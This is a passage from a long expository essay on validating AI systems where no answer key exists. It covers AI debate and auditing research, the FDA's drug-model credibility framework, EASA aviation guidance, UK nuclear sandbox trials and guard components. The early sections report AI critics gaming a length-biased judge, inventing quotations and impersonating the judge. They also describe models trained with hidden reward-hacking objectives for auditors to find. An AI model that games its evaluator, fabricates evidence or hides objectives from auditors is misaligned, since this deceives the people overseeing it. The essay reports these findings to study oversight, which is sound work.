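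This worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early trials without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. Even with a limit, it invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Kenton and colleagues think that models will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In mathematics, the team could confirm that its restriction worked by comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference answers. A developer in a field without reference answers could see who won each debate but could not check whether the verdict was correct.

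### Planted answers

Some questions about a model have no answer key even in principle, such as whether it has picked up an aim that its developers didn't intend. Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, the objective was a form of reward hacking. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a collection of models with hidden objectives.

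With four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the test, because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* addresses this by testing auditing tools on many models that differ in their planted behaviours, their training and how well they conceal what they do. Even a large test needs some models with nothing planted in them, to expose tools that flag every model.

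It is also unclear how well success with planted traits carries over to traits that arise by themselves. Planted traits may leave clearer traces than traits that develop gradually during ordinary training, but they could also be harder to find if researchers have trained the model to hide them. Auditors could partly address this by practising on bad habits that arose naturally and that someone else has already identified. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, nobody planted the habit of impersonating the judge, and the researchers could connect it with wrong answers because they had an answer key.

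The way a developer uses audits can weaken the evidence further. Anthropic has described a plan to audit a model at several points during its development, and to return to an earlier stage and try again if an audit finds signs of trouble. This is a sensible way to catch problems, but a developer who keeps retraining until the audit finds nothing is using the audit as a "validation set" in the machine-learning sense, and the retraining may have removed only the signs that the audit tests for. An audit method that the developer has not used to guide retraining would give better evidence.

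### From known answers to unknown ones

Cotra argued that techniques that work in sandwiching have a good chance of continuing to work when the model surpasses the best human experts. If a technique helps people at different levels of ability in several fields, there is no particular reason for it to fail just above the experts' level. A commenter on her post replied that business owners have had the same problem with their lawyers for centuries. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but can't judge the wording, and an owner who understood the law would still usually get a better contract than one who didn't.

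The debate experiments give the objection some support, since they show that a procedure can help one judge and harm another. Debates that helped GPT-5.2 lowered Gemma's score by 25 points. The best procedure may also depend on the gap between the judge and the models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers try to settle their differences step by step. With one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Testing only the stronger judges would have led to the wrong choice of procedure for the weakest.

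The natural response is to test many gaps and look for a trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each model got one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D, such that the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge succeeds 50% of the time when its rating equals the debater's, and about 76% of the time when its rating is 200 points higher. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ability had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters, presumably because both sides of a debate gain equally from extra ability. This is encouraging because it suggests that stronger debaters won't necessarily overwhelm a given judge. But on another set of questions, general ability made little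 difference to either rating.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people used a trusted model to judge a somewhat stronger one, then trusted that one to judge the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of successfully supervising a model 400 points above the first judge in general ability, and a lower chance for stronger models. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a fitted line, but it shows how a procedure that looks good in a single test can become unreliable when repeated in a chain.

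Predicting from a trend also requires the trend to continue beyond the data, as with the Greenland glacier model's prediction of ice loss in 2100. Researchers can at least test how well such predictions have worked so far by fitting the trend to older judges and debaters, predicting the results for the newest models, and then running the debates. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the trend holds as models improve. But each round needs questions that are hard for the models and have answers someone knows, and these run out as models overtake experts in a field.

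Computer-checked proofs could supply more test cases. Researchers could show judges a debate about an ordinary written proof, without telling them that a computer had already checked a faithful formal version of it, and mix in proofs with known errors. This would test debate on problems that no available mathematician could have judged unaided. The results might not carry over to other fields, because a mistake in mathematics is usually in a specific place that a critic can point to. Anyone relying on debate for medical advice would need a separate argument that critics can expose bad advice as clearly as a faulty line in a proof.

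## The FDA's credibility framework: more evidence as more depends on the model

A debate or a panel of doctors may provide enough evidence for one use of a model but far too little for another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a framework for deciding how much evidence is needed when an AI model's outputs help to show that a drug is safe, effective or properly made. The more the decision depends on the model, and the more harm a wrong decision would do, the more evidence a company has to provide.

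The framework comes from the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). A note from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (24 August 2026), still calls it a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, and a company could use another method that satisfies the law. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from its drug centre, the draft draws on more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The draft's two examples are invented, however.

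### Two models, two kinds of risk

A company starts with a question of interest, such as whether a vial contains enough of a drug. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question, including whether other evidence will inform the answer. The company then rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that result is. Together they make up the model risk, so the same model can carry different risks in different uses.

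The FDA applies these ideas to two imaginary drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants a model to identify participants who can safely go home. Drug B is an injectable in multi-dose vials, and the manufacturer wants a model to check how full each vial is.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
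| Question of interest | Which participants are at low risk and don't need monitoring in hospital? | Do the vials meet the specification for fill volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts the risk of the reaction from baseline characteristics and lab values | Looks for wrong volumes in images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch |
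| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The manufacturer can empty a vial and measure what was in it, but no instrument measures a participant's risk. The company can compare the model's predictions with who had the reaction in the earlier trials. But as with forecasts, one outcome can't show that one prediction was wrong, so the company can only test the predictions on groups of participants.

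Suppose the model would have put 600 of the earlier participants in the low-risk group, and none of them had the reaction. With no reactions among 600 people, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate in this group is below about one in 200. If the new trial sends 400 people home, a rate just under that limit would mean about two life-threatening reactions outside hospital. The calculation also assumes that the new participants resemble the earlier ones. Nobody watches people as closely at home, so the company may miss milder reactions in the group where it most needs to know about them.

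The vial sample is better evidence, but it detects some faults more reliably than others. If a machine underfills a whole batch, the sample will reveal it even if the model misses it. But if only one vial in a hundred is underfilled, a random sample of 30 has about a 26% chance of including one. The model is nearly the only check for isolated faults, so rating its influence "low" seems to understate it. The manufacturer can also use the sample to validate the model, which the FDA's example doesn't mention. Each sampled vial has both a measured volume and a model result, so if the vials are drawn at random, every batch provides a new validation sample.

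Changing one fact at a time shows how the ratings work. If Drug B's manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the model's influence and the model risk would both become high, and the manufacturer would need evidence as strong as Drug A's company does. If Drug A caused only a brief headache, the decision consequence would be low, and the model risk presumably medium. If a nurse examined every low-risk participant for early signs of the reaction before they left, the model's influence would fall. The decision consequence would stay high, because the FDA wants companies to rate it without considering how they use the model, and sending the wrong person home is just as dangerous whether the model or the nurse makes the mistake.

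### The seven steps

The ratings make up the third of seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA calls a model "credible" when there is evidence to justify trusting its performance in a particular context of use. Credibility in this sense is close to validation. The FDA doesn't use the word "validation" for what machine learning calls the "validation set", which it calls tuning data.

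Most of the work is in step 4, where the company writes a plan describing the model, its training, where the data came from and how people labelled them. The plan also explains how the company will test the finished model on data not used in development. For Drug A these might come from a different clinical trial, and for Drug B from different batches. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance figure. If a person will work with the model, it wants the company to test the two together. The FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, but all of it and more for a high-risk one, with stricter criteria for acceptable performance.

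If the evidence is too weak at step 7, the company can test the model more rigorously, add development data, add controls to limit the harm, try a different kind of model, or revise or abandon the context of use. It can also bring in other evidence to reduce the model's influence. This last option is especially useful for outputs without reference answers, because the company can rely less on the model even if it can't show that the model is right.

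That works only if the other evidence is independent of the model. A nurse adds evidence by examining the participant, but adds almost none by reading "low risk" on a screen and signing the form. In the same way, the ninth AI judge added little to a panel whose members made the same mistakes.

### From simulations to learned models

The FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and model risk from V&V 40, an ASME standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices, such as those used to calculate the stresses in an implant. The concepts transfer easily to AI because they concern the decision and would apply equally to a simulation, a neural network or a person, but the evidence transfers less well.

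*Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of ML predictors* (Aldieri, Babarenda Gamage and colleagues, 2025) proposes largely the same procedure for both kinds of model. Seven specialists in computer models for medicine wrote the statement, and 35 members of their professional community supported it. Under the procedure, the developer sets the largest error that would still leave the prediction useful, then compares predictions with true values, works out where the errors come from, and checks that each kind of error is distributed as expected.

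In their view, a measurement can supply true values only if its own error is at most a tenth of the largest acceptable error. Suppose a vial of Drug B should supply ten doses of 1 ml, and doctors can accept a last dose that is a tenth too small. The largest acceptable error is then 0.1 ml, so the manufacturer has to measure the sampled vials to within 0.01 ml, which it can do by weighing them before and after emptying.

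The two kinds of model differ in how the developer can judge whether the results will hold in routine use. The designer of a physics-based simulation knows from established science which quantities affect the result. If the simulation includes all of them, the designer mainly has to check that new cases stay within the range where the science applies. A learned model includes whatever helped to predict the answer in its training data. It may ignore a quantity that matters if that quantity hardly varied in those data. Aldieri and colleagues call such a quantity "silent".

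Suppose Drug A's earlier trials admitted only people with healthy kidneys. Kidney function could not have helped the model predict the reaction, so the model doesn't use it. The new trial admits people with kidney disease, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly, and the model labels some of them low risk. Test data from another earlier trial would not have exposed the problem, because everyone in that trial had healthy kidneys too.

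Aldieri and colleagues suggest two remedies. Regulators can limit approval to people like those in the test data, and extend it as the developer tests the model on more varied groups. The developer can also add a safety layer that compares each new patient with the people in the training and test data, and withholds the prediction or warns the doctor if the patient is unusual. For this to work, the developer has to record many quantities that the model never uses, perhaps 20 when the model needs five. In the example, the safety layer would flag the patients with kidney disease only if someone had recorded kidney function in the earlier trials.

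### When the reference is a doctor's opinion

Aldieri and colleagues focus on single numbers and expect extending their approach to categories to raise only practical difficulties, not conceptual ones. That seems too optimistic, because MYCIN's raters agreed on only 59% of prescriptions, and nobody has an instrument ten times more accurate than a specialist for deciding whether a prescription is acceptable.

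Opinions of this kind do come up in drug trials. The FDA's draft mentions tools that help to "adjudicate endpoints", which means deciding whether what happened to a participant counts as, say, a heart attack. The reference answer is usually the verdict of a committee of doctors. In such cases the FDA asks the company to explain how it established the labels, describe the "reference method" behind the test data and summarise how well that method performs. It sets no minimum for that performance and doesn't explain how to measure it when the method is a group of doctors.

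This gap matters most for high-risk models. Suppose the committee is right about 90% of cases and a model is right about 95%, with independent mistakes. As with two AI judges, the model then matches the committee on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of cases. A perfect model would match it on 90%. A model that had learned to copy the committee, mistakes included, would match it on 100% while being right only 90% of the time. If the company raised its pass mark to 92% because the model risk was high, it would reject the better model and the perfect one, and accept the copy.

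Stricter criteria therefore help only up to the accuracy of the reference. Beyond that, the company has to either reduce the model's influence or improve the reference, for instance by giving the committee more information or more time to discuss hard cases. If the company reported how often the doctors agree with each other, the FDA would at least know that a high pass mark may mean little.

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes a further complication that arises in human evaluation, which it defines as experts both establishing the reference standard and judging the model's outputs. Experts can notice subtle signs that automated measures miss, but if the same doctors do both jobs, no one will notice a mistake they all make.

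### How much is "commensurate"?

The FDA mainly asks that the evidence be "commensurate with the AI model risk", but it sets no threshold. Drug A's company learns that its model is high risk, but not how accurate the model has to be or how many participants to test it on. Both of the FDA's examples stop after step 3, before the steps that deal with evidence. The FDA explains that the right activities depend on details of each drug programme that an invented example can't capture.

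The reply is convincing as an argument against a single number for every model. The limit of 0.1 ml for Drug B came from the size of a dose and would be meaningless for Drug A. For Drug A, the acceptable rate of reactions depends on how often the reaction kills people outside hospital and how much participants gain from going home. Someone has to decide how to weigh these against each other, because no test of the model can settle it.

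The order of the steps gives some protection against convenient decisions. The company writes its plan before carrying it out and has to report any departures, and the FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with it first. But two companies with similar models could still agree on different thresholds with different reviewers. A few examples carried through to step 7, with numbers, would make that less likely without forcing one threshold on everyone. (Aviation authorities do publish numerical failure targets.)

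### What regulators have said about generative AI

The FDA's centre for medical devices, which is separate from its drug centre, published a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that presents the paper, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500, with widely differing advice. In September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA is planning for products it has not yet authorised.

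The paper has a risk matrix much like the one for drugs. One axis is again the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The other runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to act, through advice to take a specific action, to a device that acts by itself. A device's position on this second axis is harder to fix in advance than model influence because, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive during the conversation. Patients may also be less able than doctors to tell whether an answer is reliable, so the same answer can carry more risk when a patient reads it.

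The FDA is considering testing these devices roughly as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, safety and communication. Its developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside real care without letting it affect patients, having clinicians judge its outputs, or conducting a clinical study. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that these two stages "essentially describe verification and validation".

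The standard for comparison may be human too. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the paper, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a "median clinician in practice". These can lead to opposite verdicts on the same device. MYCIN's prescriptions got more approval than any human prescriber's, so it would have beaten the median clinician, but the specialists still rejected 35% of them. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists.

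The new paper leaves the threshold as open as the drug guidance does. Covington objects that it doesn't describe the level of scrutiny for each region of the matrix. Lenz objects that it doesn't explain how developers should determine acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary, and thinks this question should have come first.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. There is a good case for it with generative AI, because no test before release can cover every question users will ask, and the company that supplies the underlying model may change it later. One option Arnold & Porter list is for clinicians to review a sample of outputs periodically. If the sample is random,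 these reviews could show that a device is getting worse, even if the clinicians disagree about many individual answers. But monitoring finds mistakes only after someone has relied on them, and with a model like Drug A's, the first sign of a mistake might be a participant who falls seriously ill at home.

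## Aircraft and nuclear plants: what the highest levels of assurance demand

An airline can't wait for monitoring to reveal that a landing system misreads runways, so aviation authorities want most of the evidence before a system enters service. Unlike the FDA, they also publish numerical targets. The worse a failure's effects could be, the rarer it has to be. Engineers also give each part of an aircraft's systems a development assurance level, from A to D, based on the worst failure it could contribute to. They have to develop and check parts with higher levels more rigorously. The table gives the usual targets for large aircraft.

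| Worst effect of a failure | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free flying needed to demonstrate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | A | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | One in 10 million | B | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | One in 100,000 | C | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
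| Minor | One in 1,000 | D | 3,000 hours, or about four months |

### Three billion hours

The last column counts each flight hour as a trial and uses the rule that it takes about 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years to reach the figure for level A, and any change to the software would restart the count. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing therefore can't establish such rates.

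Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and also considered how much confidence a long run without failure justifies. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how often a system fails and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system gets through another s hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000, but only about a one in 100,000 chance of getting through the next billion. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

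Simulation helps less than it seems to, because it tests only the conditions the simulator reproduces. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, would get through three billion hours in under four years, but none of those hours would include low sun on a wet runway if the simulator didn't reproduce it.

Developers of ordinary flight software trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, and they run tests that exercise each decision in the code. At the highest assurance level, someone other than the author has to check much of this work. Nobody has to measure a failure rate for the software itself. The approach assumes that people who understand all of the code will notice the dangerous parts. A neural network recognises runways using millions of numbers set by training, so it has no code for "runway" that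 anyone could trace to a requirement.

### Criticality and authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has been drafting guidance to fill this gap. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, EASA says it will initially accept learned components in aircraft only at levels C and D, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels still lack an accepted method. The arithmetic above supports this limit, since a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could demonstrate the rate for level C in one year.

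Engineers can often develop two independent parts to a lower assurance level than the function they perform together, because both would have to fail at once. EASA also doesn't allow such reductions inside the AI component. This seems wise, since two networks trained on similar images may misread the same runway, just as the nine AI judges made many of the same mistakes.

Instead of traceable code, EASA asks for learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the conditions of use. The developer first defines an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component should work. For the landing camera, this might cover distance, height, visibility and time of day. The developer must then show that the data represent this domain, keep the test data separate, and quantify how much worse the network could perform on new images. Other objectives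 cover small changes to the input and adverse conditions. In service, the system should also monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes to see how much data falls in each. Three parameters with ten intervals each produce 1,000 boxes, but ten parameters produce ten billion, so the developer has to argue that most of them are impossible or can share evidence. Even full coverage can miss a condition that nobody listed as a parameter. For example, if the parameters don't include whether a runway is closed, every box could be full without a single image of the painted crosses that mark a closed runway.

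How much of this evidence the developer needs depends partly on the assurance level. As that level rises, an objective may go from optional to required, and then to required with independent checking. The amount of evidence also depends on the AI level, which describes how much authority the human keeps. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four main AI levels. Level 0 covers AI that processes information in the background, with no link to a decision. The subdivisions in the table follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the latest draft of the concept paper. The landing examples are invented.

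| AI level | Who decides | A landing system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The human, who perceives more with the AI's help | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | The human, with the AI's help in choosing | Recommends abandoning the approach |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the human's goal, and the human can override it | Steers towards the runway the pilot selected |
| 2B | The human and the AI share a goal and divide the work as they go | Proposes another runway when the wind changes, and agrees with the pilot who will steer |
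| 3A | The AI, with a human who can step in when alerted | Lands by itself while someone on the ground is on call |
| 3B | The AI, with no human involved | Lands by itself |

According to mefby, every application needs an initial analysis of safety, security and ethics, and the depth of the remaining work depends on criticality and AI level. Some of EASA's objectives make sense only when the system shares decisions with the pilot. For example, the system should be able to detect when the pilot is deciding badly under time pressure and to respond to the pilot's arguments. A judgment that the pilot is deciding badly is a semantic output, and two experienced captains may disagree about it. Giving the system more authority can therefore add outputs that have no reference answers.

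EASA treats the two scales as largely independent, so even a level 1A system can be safety-critical. A pilot landing in fog makes every decision, but may have to rely almost entirely on the outline on the display. The AI level therefore corresponds only roughly to model influence in the FDA's framework.

### Rules still in draft

EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, adding level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August. According to mefby, the proposal would let a developer lower the required assurance level by one if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A good argument for this is that a camera that works when GPS fails may prevent more accidents than it causes, and demanding too much evidence could keep it off aircraft that would be safer with it. But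 showing a net benefit means estimating both how many accidents the camera prevents and how many it causes. Both numbers are tiny, and the second is the one that was so hard to estimate through testing.

The formal rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will not allow certified systems to keep learning in service for now. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

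Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in mid-2027. Until then, developers can find out what EASA will ask but won't always know which answers it will accept.

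### When someone checks every output

Some AI tools in aviation are used only on the ground, to help engineers write documents or search records. EASA's 2026 conference paper proposes that such a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its task) if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without this check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

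A computer-checked proof is the ideal case, because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Most outputs are harder to check fully. Suppose a tool searches 50,000 incident reports for smoke in the cabin and returns 40. An engineer who reads only those 40 won't find the ones the tool missed. The check also has to be independent of the tool.

### When the labels are wrong

Checking and testing both need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and at high levels of assurance even a good set of labels may not be accurate enough. Suppose people label test images as showing a usable runway or not, and 1% of their labels are wrong. A perfect system disagrees with the labels on 1.00% of the images. A system that makes one mistake in 10,000, independently of the labels, disagrees whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens on

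0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01%

of the images. Telling these systems apart reliably would take about eight million labelled images, even if the developer knew that exactly 1% of the labels were wrong. If the true figure could be 1.01%, no number of images is enough, because a perfect system would then get the same result as the imperfect one.

Having experts adjudicate the disagreements works much better. In a million images, about 10,000 labels are wrong and the imperfect system makes 100 mistakes. The labels and the system disagree on about 10,100 images. If careful experts look at just those, they will find 99 of the system's 100 mistakes. They will miss the last one because the label on that image is wrong too.

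This works only if the network hasn't learned the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the labellers tend to miss faint crosses on closed runways, and the million images include 5,000 such cases. If the network misses them as well, it agrees with the labels, and no expert looks at those images. The developer then reports about 100 mistakes when the true number is about 5,100.

The experts could find shared mistakes by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one agreement in 10,000 is a shared mistake, they would need to review about 30,000 agreements and find no mistakes, and their own error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000. Using the runway's surveyed corner coordinates avoids this problem.

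### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste

Nuclear regulators face the same limits, often with far less data. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a sandbox, in which regulators and companies work out how they might justify a planned system before anyone seeks approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the results for two uses, inspecting welds and managing waste.

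Radiographers currently examine images of welds for pores, wormholes and places where the metal has not fused, any of which could let radioactive material leak. In the planned system, one network flags images with defects and clears the rest, and a second decides which defects need action. A radiographer then reviews every image the second network marks for action, but checks the cleared images only periodically.

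The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting such a defect, shown with 95% confidence. That takes 29 defects detected without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Even 29 can be hard to collect because good manufacturing produces few defects. Each type of defect also needs its own test, since a network that finds pores may still miss a lack of fusion. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic data. If developers use synthetic data, they would need evidence that the artificial defects are as hard to find as real ones, as with planted traits in AI audits.

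The developers train and test the models only on images with defects. This is a serious gap, because a network that flagged every weld would get a perfect score, and the test can't show how many sound welds the system would send for review. ONR points out that developers have to balance false alarms, which create extra work, against missed defects, which create danger. They can't do that sensibly without measuring both.

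The periodic checks are also a weak safeguard against missed defects. Suppose 10,000 welds include 20 with defects that need action. A system that just meets the target would miss two. If a radiographer looks at 5% of the cleared images, the chance of seeing at least one of the two is about 10%. On average, the radiographer would have to check around 5,000 images to find one missed defect. Few people would stay alert for that long, and ONR warns about fatigue, excessive trust in the AI and the gradual loss of skills. The checks could still be useful as a validation sample if the radiographer chose the images at random, but it would take years to collect enough.

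One of the waste systems has much better reference answers. It films drops of radioactive sludge, uses a network to outline each drop, and calculates from the change in shape how runny the sludge is. An operator then decides how far to fill the storage container. The developers will probably train the system on materials whose properties they know. Their preliminary target is for the network to be right about at least two of every three drops. If it were right about each drop 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would meet that target in 97% of sets of three. But the mistakes may not be independent, because poor lighting could cause errors on all three drops at once.

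Another system separates intermediate-level from low-level waste by looking for particular items in the mix. Its network currently detects about 80% of these items. The existing manual process, which combines inspection with gamma measurements, has put no items in the wrong category. A gamma detector that doesn't use AI verifies the radioactivity of the items the network picks out. As with the search for smoke reports, the problem is the items the network misses, because the detector doesn't measure them. If it measured everything, a missed item would matter much less.

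ONR found no fundamental reason why these systems couldn't satisfy existing regulation. But in some of them, AI plays a minor role and later steps would catch some of its mistakes. For uses where a failure would have significant consequences, ONR cites separate research it commissioned, which found that researchers had so far been "unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security". Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), one of the commissioned reports, attributes the difficulty to current AI's opaque decision process and the fact that its expected behaviour generally isn't fully specified. Engineers therefore struggle to work out what could go wrong, and tests can cover only some of the possible failures. ONR adds that it now sees signs that a suitable overall design could make some systems safe enough.

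### Assurance cases

Since no single test is enough, the sandbox participants practised combining evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe or fit enough for a stated use. They had to support three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. One model for their work was AMLAS, a University of York method for systems with learned components. Developers using it work from the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, filling in a pattern of argument at each stage.

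For the welds, the top claim might be that the system detects 90% of the defects that need action at a particular plant. A test with 29 detections out of 29 supports this only if the test defects resemble those at the plant. That resemblance is a separate claim, which needs evidence about the thickness of the metal, the welding method and the equipment that made the images. This structure is close to Kane's chain of inferences in psychological testing. It also helps when something changes, because a new camera, for example, undermines only some of the claims.

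A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, in large part because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. One remedy is to have someone look for ways each claim could be false even if the evidence for it is true. That can expose a weak argument, but it doesn't supply missing evidence about a neural network.

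### Guards around the learned component

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that high assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want engineers to rely on the learned component as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler parts that can block its dangerous outputs.

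A guard for the landing system could compare the camera's position estimate with the aircraft's inertial navigation, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and needs no outside signal. Suppose inertial navigation drifts by a nautical mile an hour once GPS fails, or about 30 metres a minute. In the first few minutes, the guard would easily detect that the camera system had identified a parallel runway 300 metres from the correct one. After ten minutes, the drift could be as large as the distance between the runways, and the guard could no longer determine which one the camera system had identified.

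Multiplying the failure rates of the network and the guard does not reduce the testing needed if engineers test the guard on the network's own errors. If the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 1,000 and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these errors, a dangerous position gets through once in a million landings. But showing the guard's miss rate by testing would take about 3,000 dangerous errors, all of them caught. At one error per 1,000 landings, that means three million landings, as many as it would take to test the whole system for a failure rate of one in a million. Engineers could produce errors artificially, but these may be easier to catch than the network's own.

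The benefit comes from making the guard so simple that engineers can understand it completely and verify it by reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the combined failure rate is then at most roughly the network's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the guard has any flaw. If engineers have good grounds to be 99.9% sure that the guard is flawless, this limit is again one in a million. They don't have to assume that different cases are difficult for the guard and the network, because a flawless guard doesn't fail on any case.

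### Can anyone specify a guard for a concept?

Even a flawless guard catches only what its specification covers. The inertial guard can be simple because it compares positions and needs no definition of "runway". But it won't detect a problem if the camera system guides the aircraft perfectly to a closed runway. Engineers could add a list of closed runways, but the guard would then depend on someone else to decide which runways are closed and keep the list up to date.

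Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. For example, a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians. Engineers can narrow that task or use different sensors, but they can't verify such a guard by reading its code, and the problem of shared mistakes returns.

A simple guard for a semantic output seems possible when people can measure the harm without agreeing on how to define the concept. The gamma detector can show that an item is too radioactive for low-level storage even if nobody can identify it. A guard for a program that recommends drugs could block doses above a fixed maximum and drugs to which the patient has a recorded allergy. But this guard would have allowed MYCIN's disputed prescription of penicillin alone for meningitis, and a rule against that prescription would have blocked the treatment that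 half of the specialists had chosen.

A guard also needs a safe fallback when it blocks an output. The pilot can usually abandon the landing and try again, and a doubtful weld can go to a radiographer. But for a patient with meningitis, waiting for a specialist may be more dangerous than an imperfect prescription. When people reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic, a guard has no safe fallback, because either removing the comment or leaving it up can wrong someone.
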